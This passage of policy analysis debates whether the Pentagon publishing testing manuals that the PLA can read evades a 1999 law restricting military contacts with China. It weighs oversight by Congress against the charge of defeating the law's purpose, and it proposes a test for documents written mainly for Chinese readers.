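Unlike the French arrangement, deliberate publication is visible to Congress. A committee can read a new testing manual on the same day as the PLA, question the officials who released it and cut their budget. Defenders of publication can also point out that the 1999 law restricts contacts and has no wording on documents that Chinese officers might read. Congress has restricted publication when it wanted to, as with secrecy orders on patents, and it has even required the Pentagon to publish some of its test results. McNaughton could describe nuclear safeguards in Ann Arbor in 1962 without needing anyone's permission for a meeting with the Soviets.

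Critics can answer that publication obeys the law's wording but defeats its purpose. Chinese officers' access to American manuals was one of the complaints that led to the law. If the secretary of defence decides that it would be too risky for officers to take PLA testers through the ten steps, and the Pentagon then posts those steps online so that the PLA will read them, it takes much of the same risk and lets North Korea read them too. Publication is also less visible than it sounds. A meeting has a date and a list of participants, but a manual meant for Beijing looks like all the others, so committee staff are unlikely to identify it.

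The critics are right about documents written mainly for the PLA, but their objection is much weaker against general procedures that American contractors and allies need anyway. One test is whether the Pentagon would still publish the document if nobody in China could read it. If so, China's benefit is a side effect of ordinary publishing. Otherwise, the Pentagon should tell the armed services committees beforehand whom the document is for and why. That would answer most of the charge of evasion, but it would not reduce the risk.

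Publishing a manual also does not exempt later correspondence about it from the contact rules. If a PLA tester emails a question about one of the steps and an American tester answers, the answer may be a defence service even though the manual is public.
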